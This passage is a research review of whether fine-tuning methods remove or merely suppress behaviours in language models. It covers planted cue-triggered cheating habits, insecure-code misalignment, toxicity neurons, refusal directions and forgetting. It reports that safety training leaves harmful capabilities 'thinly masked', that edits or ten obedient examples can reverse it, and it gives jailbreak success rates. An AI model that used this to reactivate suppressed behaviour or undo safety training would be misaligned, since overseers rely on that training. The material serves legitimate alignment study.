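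DPO failed in eight of nine conditions, with an average reduction of about 1 point. The researchers attribute this to *margin saturation*. The DPO loss depends on how far training has shifted the odds between two answers, not on which answer the model now prefers. Suppose the faulty model initially prefers the cheating answer by a million to one and β = 1. When training has widened the gap Δ_w − Δ_l to 5, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.007 and the gradient is almost zero. The odds have improved by a factor of 148, but they still favour cheating by more than 6,000 to one.

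This explanation is sound for a large β, but it doesn't cover everything the project found. At β = 0.1, the gap would have to reach 50 before the loss was that small, and a gap of 50 would reverse almost any preference. Yet DPO failed at every β from 0.01 to 1. Training may have been too weak, or the lost probability may have gone to other wordings of the cheating answer. The largest model's reported loss also fell from 1.59 to −7.70. The standard DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can't be negative, so those runs may not have used it.

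There is evidence that DPO can do much better. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six methods for making chat models safe again after fine-tuning had made them harmful. DPO generally restored the most safety, but it also reduced general ability the most.

The project's researchers list several weaknesses. Their objectives are toys, triggered by short and obvious cues. The cleanup data matched the planted fault exactly, which favours SFT, since SFT overwrites answers to the kind of question that carried the fault, but real developers may not know what went wrong or where. The 20-billion-parameter model also followed the cues between 88% and 98% of the time before anyone planted the habit, so removing the habit from it hardly tests the removal of something new.

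After SFT, the smaller models followed the cues no more often than models that never received the planted training. The researchers call this erasure, but comparing outputs can't rule out suppression.

### A second test with less extreme faults

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, planted a similar but less consistent cheating habit. The next table shows accuracy without a cue, and the share of correct answers that changed to the planted wrong answer when a cue was added.

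| Model | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 | 26.1 | 53.8 | 19.8 |
| With planted habit | 45.5 | 70.3 | 46.8 | 71.9 |
| SFT | 57.2 | 5.9 | 47.4 | 3.9 |
| GRPO | 56.1 | 6.6 | 25.1 | 74.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 56.0 | 7.2 | 40.8 | 1.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 | 2.0 | 49.7 | 1.6 |

GRPO worked about as well as SFT on the larger model. This makes sense because a model that cheats 70% of the time still produces honest answers to reinforce. GRPO failed on the smaller model, which He and colleagues attribute to a lack of variation in its samples. That can't fully explain the result, because with no training signal the model would have stayed roughly as it was, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by nearly half. Evidently, a few noisy updates left it worse off than no updates would have.

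They also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful replies to 29.5% of open-ended prompts. No specific cue triggers this fault, so the cleanup had to use general safety data. SFT reduced harmful replies to 3.8%, while GRPO alone reduced them to 0.25%. The ranking from the unfinished project therefore doesn't hold for every fault. SFT did best when the model almost always showed the fault and the training data targeted it directly, whereas GRPO did best when the fault appeared in fewer than a third of replies.

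### One property or two?

On-policy training leaves unchanged whatever does not vary across its samples, whether that is a correct capital city or a habit of cheating. It therefore preserves a fault that appears in practically every sample for the same reason that it preserves knowledge. It also preserves a fault that no training prompt brings out.

Training on the model's own outputs with reinforcement learning can remove bad behaviour without disturbing much else if the model already behaves well some of the time. The nearest distribution without the fault is then close to the model's current one. This is the case in most safety training of chat models, which already refuse many harmful requests. Niu and colleagues' results with NSPO, which uses GRPO, are one example. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also reports that RL gave reasoning models a better balance between safety and reasoning than SFT did.

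SFT can likewise weaken both bad behaviour and earlier training that suppressed it. After GRPO had failed on Qwen3-4B, He et al. trained the model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating, and its cheating rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. But when they gave the same training to a GPT-OSS-20B model in which SFT had already reduced cheating, the rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1%.

Combining the methods is an obvious remedy, since SFT can introduce a good answer for reinforcement learning (RL) to build on. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that RL hardly converged without SFT first, because the untrained model rarely produced anything worth rewarding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) similarly argues that if a medical assistant never takes a rare but vital safety step, RL has nothing to reinforce, and the developer has to supply examples.

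A short round of SFT beforehand made GRPO work on Qwen3-4B, but the resulting model was 6.6 points less accurate on ordinary questions than one trained with SFT alone. Starting with SFT gave GRPO no advantage in reducing the harmful replies that came from training on insecure code.

He and colleagues' method, PEARL, combines the two kinds of data differently. It stores bad answers from the faulty model, cuts them off at random points and has the model in training continue from there. GRPO then rewards continuations that recover, and only the continuation counts towards the update. The model still learns from its own text, but it starts from positions it might not otherwise reach. Without any SFT, PEARL removed nearly all the cheating in both models and kept more accuracy than the other methods. When He and colleagues later retrained the cleaned GPT-OSS-20B models on insecure code, harmful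 replies stayed at 0.12% with PEARL and rose to 1.5% with GRPO, although both methods had sampled the same number of answers.

PEARL clearly did worse than plain SFT in only one case, when Qwen3-4B relapsed further after 2,000 new examples of cheating. The method also needs a collection of bad answers and a judge that can recognise them, so it can only remove faults that a developer has already found.

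## What changes inside a model when a behaviour is suppressed?

To find out whether training removed a behaviour, such as the planted cheating habits, or only suppressed it, researchers have to examine not only the model's outputs but also its weights and the numbers it computes as it processes text.

### Residual streams, value vectors and probes

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, the residual stream is the hidden state h that determines the score of each possible next token.

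A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately, and its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=\varphi(\langle k_i,h\rangle)$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one neuron. The neuron's key vector k_i and value vector v_i are weights, so they are the same for every prompt, while its activation m_i depends on the text. The function φ stays near zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones, so a neuron adds much of its value vector only when the residual stream points roughly the same way as its key vector. This changes the score of a token z by about m_i⟨W_z, v_i⟩, where W_z is the token's output vector. Researchers can therefore see what a value vector promotes by checking which tokens' scores it raises most.

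A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these internal numbers. Training it on texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless gives a direction w along which toxic texts tend to lie further out than harmless ones. An accurate probe shows that the residual stream carries information about whether a text is toxic, but not that the model uses this information when writing. Researchers test whether the model uses it by moving the residual stream along w and checking whether the outputs change.

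### Toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used these tools to study how DPO stops a model from producing insults and obscenities. They first studied GPT2-medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. They trained a probe on more than 500,000 labelled comments, and it classified new ones with 94% accuracy. They then searched the model's roughly 98,000 value vectors for those most similar to the probe's direction and found several that promoted swear words or insults.

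These vectors could affect what the model wrote. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting a multiple of one toxic value vector from the residual stream in the last layer lowered the average to 0.305.

For DPO, Lee and colleagues generated 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's normal output, and the rejected one was toxic text it produced when steered with the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 23.34.

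The toxic value vectors had hardly changed. Throughout the model, the weights before and after DPO had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences were also tiny in absolute terms. The cosine similarity alone would be weak evidence, because a vector can gain a perpendicular component 14% of its original length and still have a similarity of 0.99 with its old self. The vectors still promoted the same words when active, but the model now activated them to a different degree.

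Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in activation to an *offset*, a small shift in the residual stream away from the toxic key vectors. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key vector (1, 0) and the residual stream is (2, 1). Their inner product is 2, so the neuron is active. If earlier layers add an offset of (−2.5, 0), the residual stream becomes (−0.5, 1), the inner product becomes −0.5, and the neuron adds almost nothing, even though its own weights haven't changed.

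The offset comes from many earlier neurons. Most neurons are inactive on any given text, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation rather than zero. DPO moved the value vectors of many such neurons slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and multiplying this change by a negative activation produces a small contribution in the direction of the offset. For example, if a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and its value vector moves by −0.001 along the offset direction, it contributes 0.0001 to the offset. With 25,000 such neurons, the total is 2.5. No single weight has to change much, which would help to explain why the model's general language ability survived.

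Since the toxic vectors were still there, Lee and colleagues could reverse the suppression. They edited the trained model without further training, and toxicity returned to its original level with no rise in perplexity, which shows that DPO had suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

The final version of *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* adds an experiment on Llama2-7B, where DPO lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. As in GPT-2, the toxic vectors remained but were less active. However, the offset pattern did not appear. Llama's MLPs multiply each neuron's activation by an extra factor, called a gate, and after DPO both the gate and the factor it multiplies were smaller for the toxic neurons. Reversing the suppression only partly worked. DPO therefore suppressed toxicity differently in the two models, and the offset is better seen as how DPO changed GPT-2 than as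 a general account of DPO.

### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

Lee and colleagues showed that toxic neurons became less active, but this could account for only a small part of the drop in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much it contributed, using *activation patching*. They took the model from before DPO, set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO, and changed nothing else. If the reduced activity of toxic neurons were the main cause, patching those neurons should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did.

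| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

Patching the toxic neurons achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. (The GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues because a different classifier graded the text.) In the first experiment on GPT-2, subtracting a single vector had achieved 60% of DPO's effect. A toxic vector can therefore have a large effect on toxicity without being the main means by which DPO reduces it.

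Most of the reduction came from small shifts across the whole network. A neuron with activation m_i and value vector v_i contributes m_i⟨v_i, w⟩ to toxicity, which is the part of its output that lies along the probe's direction w. DPO can lower this contribution by reducing the activation of a neuron whose value vector points towards toxicity. It can also raise the activation of a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity, which Yang, Sondej and colleagues call an anti-toxic neuron. If ⟨v_i, w⟩ is −0.5 and the activation rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the contribution goes from −0.1 to −0.2, so the neuron counteracts toxicity more strongly. The table splits both kinds of neuron by whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives four groups.

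Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the others. This is partly because the groups include only the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell, which were 52% to 58% of the total, and leave out the rest, whose contribution mostly rose. A second experiment is more convincing because it didn't use the DPO-trained model. Yang, Sondej and colleagues shifted the activations of 55% of the neurons by just 1%, down for toxic neurons and up for anti-toxic ones. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, although Llama's continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared less wording with the originals than they did after DPO. Like the filter in the novelist example, this method suppresses a behaviour without changing the model's weights.

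The share due to toxic neurons depends on the method, but it is below a third in every version of the analysis. An earlier version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, gave 31.8%, and another, *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO*, gave 4.9%.

The two accounts mostly agree, and Lee co-wrote the later one. In both, DPO barely changes the weights, the toxic value vectors remain, and the model writes less toxic text because many small changes in activation add up. Yang, Sondej and colleagues describe the toxic capability as "merely thinly masked". The disagreement matters to a developer who hopes to make suppression permanent by deleting the toxic neurons. If toxicity depends on signals spread over the whole network, deleting a few hundred neurons would leave most of those signals in place.

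Both studies share the weakness of measuring toxicity along only one direction. For GPT-2, the probe that defined this direction had also steered the model when it wrote the rejected training examples. When Yang, Sondej and colleagues used three directions, they found that the same neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another. Toxicity may also be unusually hard to remove because a model needs to represent swear words to understand text that contains them, whereas it doesn't need a novelist's address for anything else.

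### Facts, truthfulness and refusal in released models

The toxicity experiments tested short training on one behaviour. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that had much longer training than that, including the finished chat models. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

The researchers used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, to find where the models process facts. It requires two sentences that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt also contains four worked examples so that the model answers TRUE or FALSE.

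1. Run the model on the true sentence and record the residual stream at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the false sentence.
3. Run it on the false sentence again, but replace the residual stream at one layer and token with the recording from the true sentence.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from FALSE towards TRUE.

Repeating the last two steps for each layer and token produces a map of where the replacement matters. Du and colleagues made these maps for seven sets of statements, including cities, number comparisons and Spanish translations. For the Llama models, the maps from before and after post-training had correlations between 0.979 and 0.998. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training has little influence on where a model stores knowledge.

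The correlations make the maps look more alike than they are. Before comparing them, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and sorted the rest into ten steps, which hides small differences. Even then, individual points differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Causal tracing also has limits. It finds where information passes through the residual stream, not which weights store it. Much of the map also follows from the sentence itself, since any model that judges whether Paris is in France has to use the word "Paris". The method also needs a fact that the model can express. If training had taught a model to answer FALSE to both sentences whatever it knew, the map could be blank whether the fact was gone or only suppressed. Developers had not tried to suppress any of the facts in these tests, so the results are evidence of preservation but provide little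 evidence about removal.

Du and colleagues also patched residual streams between the base model and the trained model. Patches from the base model nearly always worked in the trained model, but patches in the other direction often failed. The trained model could still use the old representations of facts, and had developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

A second test compared the model's *truthfulness direction*, the average difference between its hidden states for true and false statements, before and after training. The two directions were very similar. A probe built on the base Llama model classified statements in the chat model about as accurately as the chat model's own probe, differing by less than four percentage points on every dataset.

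By contrast, when Du and colleagues used the same method to find a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, the base model's direction had little in common with those of the trained models. Adding the chat model's own refusal direction to its residual stream made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. But the same base direction made a different model, trained only with SFT, refuse 85%, so the change was not equally large in both models. Different organisations trained the two models, so we can't tell which stage of training was responsible.

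This is roughly what one would expect if developers suppress harmful answers by changing when a model refuses, without changing the underlying knowledge. A direct test would compare a model's internal representation of a dangerous fact before and after safety training.

### Does the training method matter?

If refusal is what training changes, the training objective might affect how the model refuses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of three models to refuse harmful requests. The first was ordinary SFT, and the second was SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a term to the SFT loss to raise the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It doesn't need a reference model.

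In the next table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests, most of them disguised, for which the attack succeeded. The second is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
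| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced refusal directions that resembled each other more than either resembled the direction produced by training on reasoning data. In Llama and Qwen, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training on reasoning data.

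Nguyen and colleagues then used patching to find which parts of the network affected refusal most. In Llama, this depended on the training method. After SFT, the largest effect came from a single attention head that worked against refusal. After reasoning training, it came from one late MLP, and after ORPO, it was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly after both SFT and ORPO. In Qwen, MLPs had the most effect regardless of the training method.

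Nguyen and colleagues argue that a safely aligned model should have three properties. Refusal should not depend on a few components, which an attacker could disable. Strengthening refusal should not damage other abilities. And developers should be able to correct refusal with small, local edits. No method achieved all three. Spreading refusal across many components, for example, makes a local edit less effective. When they adjusted one attention head in the Gemma model trained with SFT, the share of successful attacks hardly fell, probably because other heads with similar effects compensated.

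To test the second property, they added increasing amounts of the refusal direction to the residual stream and measured accuracy on 200 MMLU questions. Llama's accuracy collapsed:

| Strength | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Gemma's accuracy stayed within about four points in all three versions, even at higher strengths. On this test, whether refusal and knowledge could be separated depended more on the model than on the training objective. Comparisons between models are rough, because the same strength can be a large change in one network and a small one in another. Adding a vector to the residual stream also disturbs everything computed from the stream, so Llama's failure doesn't mean that safety training had to make it lose that much knowledge.

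The trilemma that Nguyen and colleagues describe is a pattern in nine trained models, and they haven't proved that the three properties exclude one another. Some of the differences attributed to the objective could come from the data. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a separate set of 11,179 examples, while the other two methods used 20,000 mostly harmless prompts. The measurements are also noisy. Between two runs of the same Gemma model on 256 harmless prompts, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance.

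### Is DPO just a steering vector?

Lee and colleagues saw the residual stream shift in a consistent direction after DPO. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that DPO does little more than add one fixed vector to a model's hidden states. They conclude that DPO teaches models how to behave without changing what they believe.

Their argument starts from the same geometry as the account of likelihood displacement, in which DPO pushes h along W_w − W_l when both answers are single tokens. This direction differs for every pair of tokens, so preferring "No" to "Yes" requires a different movement from preferring "Paris" to "Rome". The loss alone doesn't imply that one vector will work for every prompt, so that claim depends on the measurements.

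Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and measured how this shifted the final-layer hidden state on new prompts. They averaged the shifts to get a vector, v\*. Most individual shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with v\*. They also combined the shifts into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the shift lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The second value was less than a tenth of the first, so the matrix was nearly *rank one*, meaning that almost every shift was a multiple of the same vector. Adding v\* to the original model's hidden states made its answers better aligned up to a point, and subtracting it from the trained model's hidden states undid most of the training.

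These results support the view that DPO leaves much of the model intact, but they don't show that a single vector explains selective suppression. Adding the same vector to every final hidden state raises and lowers the same tokens on every prompt. If it makes "Sorry" more likely as the first word when a user asks for a poison recipe, it does the same when a user asks for a cake recipe. To refuse only the poison request, the model has to make the shift larger for that prompt. Raina and colleagues allow for this by multiplying v\* by a number α(x) that depends on the prompt, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. But earlier layers then have to compute α(x), so those layers determine what the model suppresses.

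The movements were also less uniform than the cosines suggest. At a cosine of 0.94, about 12% of a movement's squared length lies outside the shared direction, so some of the change could be specific to the prompt. Showing that the pattern is peculiar to DPO would also require the same measurement after SFT on the preferred answers. None of the experiments measures belief separately from behaviour. The stable truthfulness direction that Du and colleagues found is closer to such a measurement and is at least consistent with the claim.

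A nearly rank-one change in hidden states can come from a full-rank change in weights. Suppose a layer's inputs are (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), and training adds 0.1 times the identity matrix to its weights. This update has full rank because it acts on every direction equally. Yet the outputs move by (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), which are almost parallel because the inputs were. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that DPO's weight updates in Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had on average 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. But rank counts every direction in which the weights changed, even slightly, so most of the change could still be concentrated in a few directions.

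### Evidence from larger models

The studies of hidden states above all used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights of much larger models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001.

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
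| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters and went through more than 8,000 training steps. SFT left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged in the models examined. DPO and reinforcement learning changed weights across almost all layers, much as the toxicity studies found in small models.

Some of the unchanged weights probably received updates too small to register. These models store numbers with only two or three significant digits, so a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, and much smaller updates are lost to rounding. Changing a small share of the weights also doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, since 4.8% of 70 billion weights is still more than 3 billion.

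Mukherjee and colleagues also investigated why so few weights change. Lee and colleagues had suspected that the KL penalty kept changes small, but removing it made little difference to the number of weights that changed. The main factor was training on text that the model was already likely to produce. The GPT-2 experiment fits this explanation, because the model had generated both the preferred and the rejected continuations itself. However, the two studies measured different things, and a KL penalty could limit how far weights move without affecting how many move.

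The toxicity results are the best guide to what carries over between models. The weights behind the behaviour remained in every model from 355 million to 8 billion parameters, but the details varied with no clear trend by model size. For example, toxic neurons accounted for 3% of the effect in a 2-billion-parameter model, 17% in a 7-billion one and 3% in an 8-billion one. Nguyen and colleagues note that research on whether these mechanisms stay the same as models grow covers models only up to about 2.8 billion parameters and has mixed results.

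We can therefore reasonably expect short preference training to leave most of the machinery for a suppressed behaviour in place in larger models too, but not that a particular offset, neuron group or attention head will reappear in them. The weight comparisons make this more plausible but don't test it, because they don't identify which weights support a harmful behaviour, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained to improve its reasoning, not to suppress a behaviour. The evidence applies even less directly to the leading models of late 2026, because they go through much more reinforcement learning than any of the models in the toxicity experiments.

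## Does longer training turn suppression into loss?

The toxicity experiments used short training runs, but companies train their deployed models for much longer. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that forgetting rises as a power law in the number of update steps, and concluded that stopping early does not avoid it. But the paper measured forgetting from the model's outputs, so its results can't show whether longer training removes more knowledge or only hides more of it.

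### Forgetting as a change of task

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from its prompt and leaves the ability to do the old task in place. A simple version of the idea treats the model's answers as a mixture over possible tasks T:

$$\pi(y \mid x)=\sum_T P(T \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, T)$$

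Suppose a model treats a question about a novelist as a request for facts with probability 0.9 and answers such requests correctly 80% of the time, so that it gives the right answer this way 72% of the time. If fine-tuning on book reviews lowers the probability that it treats the question as a factual request to 0.05, it gives the right answer this way only 4% of the time, even though it is as good at factual requests as before. A prompt that makes the task clear should bring the answer back. Kotha and colleagues found that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) describes their method, conjugate prompting, as counteracting the change in how the model infers the task.

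If no prompt brings out an ability, the ability may be gone, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) instead measured how quickly models relearn an ability. They trained small models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then trained the models to write twists again and compared them with a model that had never learned to. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for one of six versions of the fine-tuning.

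| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then stopped | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first model relearned faster, so it had kept something useful. The control is essential because any model that writes stories well might learn twists quickly. The exact percentages are less reliable, since nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from few stories. In four of the six versions, the fine-tuning had also left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so there was less suppression to undo.

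Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half returned to nearly 100% when retraining started from step 150, and to 96% when it started from the end of training on the new people. The model could not have learned those facts from the retraining data, so it must have kept them.

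They call this *spurious forgetting* and report a similar effect in safety training. Training on ten examples that recast Llama-2-7B-Chat as an absolutely obedient agent lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals raised it to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, because ten refusals may be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch. In the safety tax experiments, Xie and colleagues used ten examples to make a much less safe model refuse almost everything.

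### Forgetting that reverses itself

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case in which some recall of old facts returned without retraining on old material. They taught a transformer two sets of biographies, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists of cities, employers and so on. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's lists. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both sets of lists, only the slow decline appeared.

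The collapse happens because questions of the same kind have similar hidden states. Suppose each one consists of a shared part of strength α and a part specific to the person. An update for one new fact then moves the hidden states of all the old facts too. The parts specific to each person mostly cancel, leaving a common movement of approximately

$$\dot h_{\text{old}} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

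where δ̄ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states. This movement favours answers from B's lists over answers from A's, but it barely changes the differences between one old fact and another. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the old facts' scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. After rescaling, a large common shift leaves only a small component that distinguishes one person from another. Once getting the new facts right requires that component, training shrinks the shift, and the old facts become readable again.

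In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, recall of the old facts recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but not when they were the manufacturers of real products. Palit and colleagues attribute this to hints in the product names, which make the common shift permanently useful. In both cases, removing the largest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, so even a lasting loss of recall can be mostly suppression. The slow decline, by contrast, affects each fact separately, and removing the common shift does not reverse it.

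### An artificial grammar with deleted rules

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long suppressed knowledge lasts. They used an artificial grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model, so that they knew exactly what the model had to learn. Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into two, then four, then eight, and finally 16 visible tokens. The main version has 24 symbols at each level and six ways to expand each one. The six expansions are synonyms, like "car" and "automobile". No pair of symbols has more than one possible parent, so each sequence can be read in only one way.

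This grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, and Luo, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on 128 million of them. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences from the smaller grammar for up to ten million steps. As in any SFT, the loss did not directly penalise the deleted rules.

Suppose a symbol can expand to "ab" or "cd", and the researchers delete "cd". They tested separately for three things:

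- **Generation:** does the model still write "cd"? They let it write sequences and counted how often it used deleted rules.
- **Representation:** does the model treat "cd" as a synonym of "ab"? They swapped one for the other in a sequence and compared the hidden states just before the last token. A similarity near 1 means the swap made almost no difference.
- **Use in context:** can the model use "cd" to predict what comes next? They measured its loss on the last token when deleted rules had produced much of the earlier text but the continuation itself followed kept rules.

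Before fine-tuning, half of the rules the model used were due for deletion. During fine-tuning, that share soon fell to nearly zero at every level of the grammar. The similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, and the loss on the context test began to rise at about the same time as the similarity fell. For a long period, then, the model could still read the deleted rules but almost never wrote them.

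A linear probe trained only on kept rules gave the same result. Such a probe could identify a symbol written with a deleted rule only if the model represented both kinds of rule in the same way.

### Steady pushes and accumulated noise

Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two kinds of change in the weights. With Adam's rescaling, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, however large the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps add up, and after t steps the weight has moved about ηt. If the gradient's sign varies randomly between batches, most steps cancel, and the typical distance is only η√t. To move a distance D therefore takes

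$$t_{\text{steady}}\approx\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{noise}}\approx\left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Taking D = 0.01 for both kinds of movement gives:

| Learning rate | Steady gradient | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |

With a learning rate one-tenth as large, the steady change takes 10 times as long and the random change 100 times as long.

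The experiments followed this pattern at learning rates (η) from 0.00003 to 0.0003. The time to stop writing deleted rules scaled as 1/η, and the time to lose their representations scaled as 1/η². A steady gradient therefore seems to drive the change in behaviour, while the representations decay as a side effect of noise that the gradient does not correct.

The formulas also imply that taking more, smaller steps can produce the same suppression with less hidden loss. If the learning rate falls tenfold and the number of steps rises tenfold, ηt is unchanged but η√t shrinks by a factor of about 3.2. In practice, more steps may not fully make up for a lower learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that training for three passes through the data instead of two at lower learning rates did not fully match the new-task gains of higher rates.

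The theory is less complete for the fast change. Rules higher in the grammar took longer to suppress, in proportion to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions kept and ℓ is the level. With three kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo, Lee and colleagues derive this factor from the size of the first gradient step, which is smaller for higher rules because they are less informative about the next token. But the derivation assumes that the features stay fixed and the model only learns to read them differently. A simplified model built on a similar assumption matched the real timing only at the bottom level, and the researchers leave the other levels as an open problem.

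### Testing the noise explanation

Representations of deleted rules might also decay because training keeps pushing against the rules long after the model has stopped using them. To test this, Luo, Lee and colleagues dropped a wrong token from the loss once its score was more than 8 below the highest score, which makes it about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. The model's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall. The rules' representations still decayed on the same schedule as before, so the continued pressure did not cause the decay.

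Two further experiments changed how far the weights could drift. One added a pull towards the original weights θ₀, and the other added weight decay, a common technique that pulls them towards zero:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\lambda(\theta_0-\theta),\qquad \theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

Neither weight decay nor a pull towards the original weights changed how quickly the model stopped writing deleted rules. A weak pull delayed the loss of representations, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run. Weight decay acts over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for a learning rate η of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1. When that was shorter than the time noise would have needed to erase the representations, they disappeared sooner. Developers who use a pull towards the original weights to preserve general knowledge should therefore expect it to preserve suppressed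 knowledge too.

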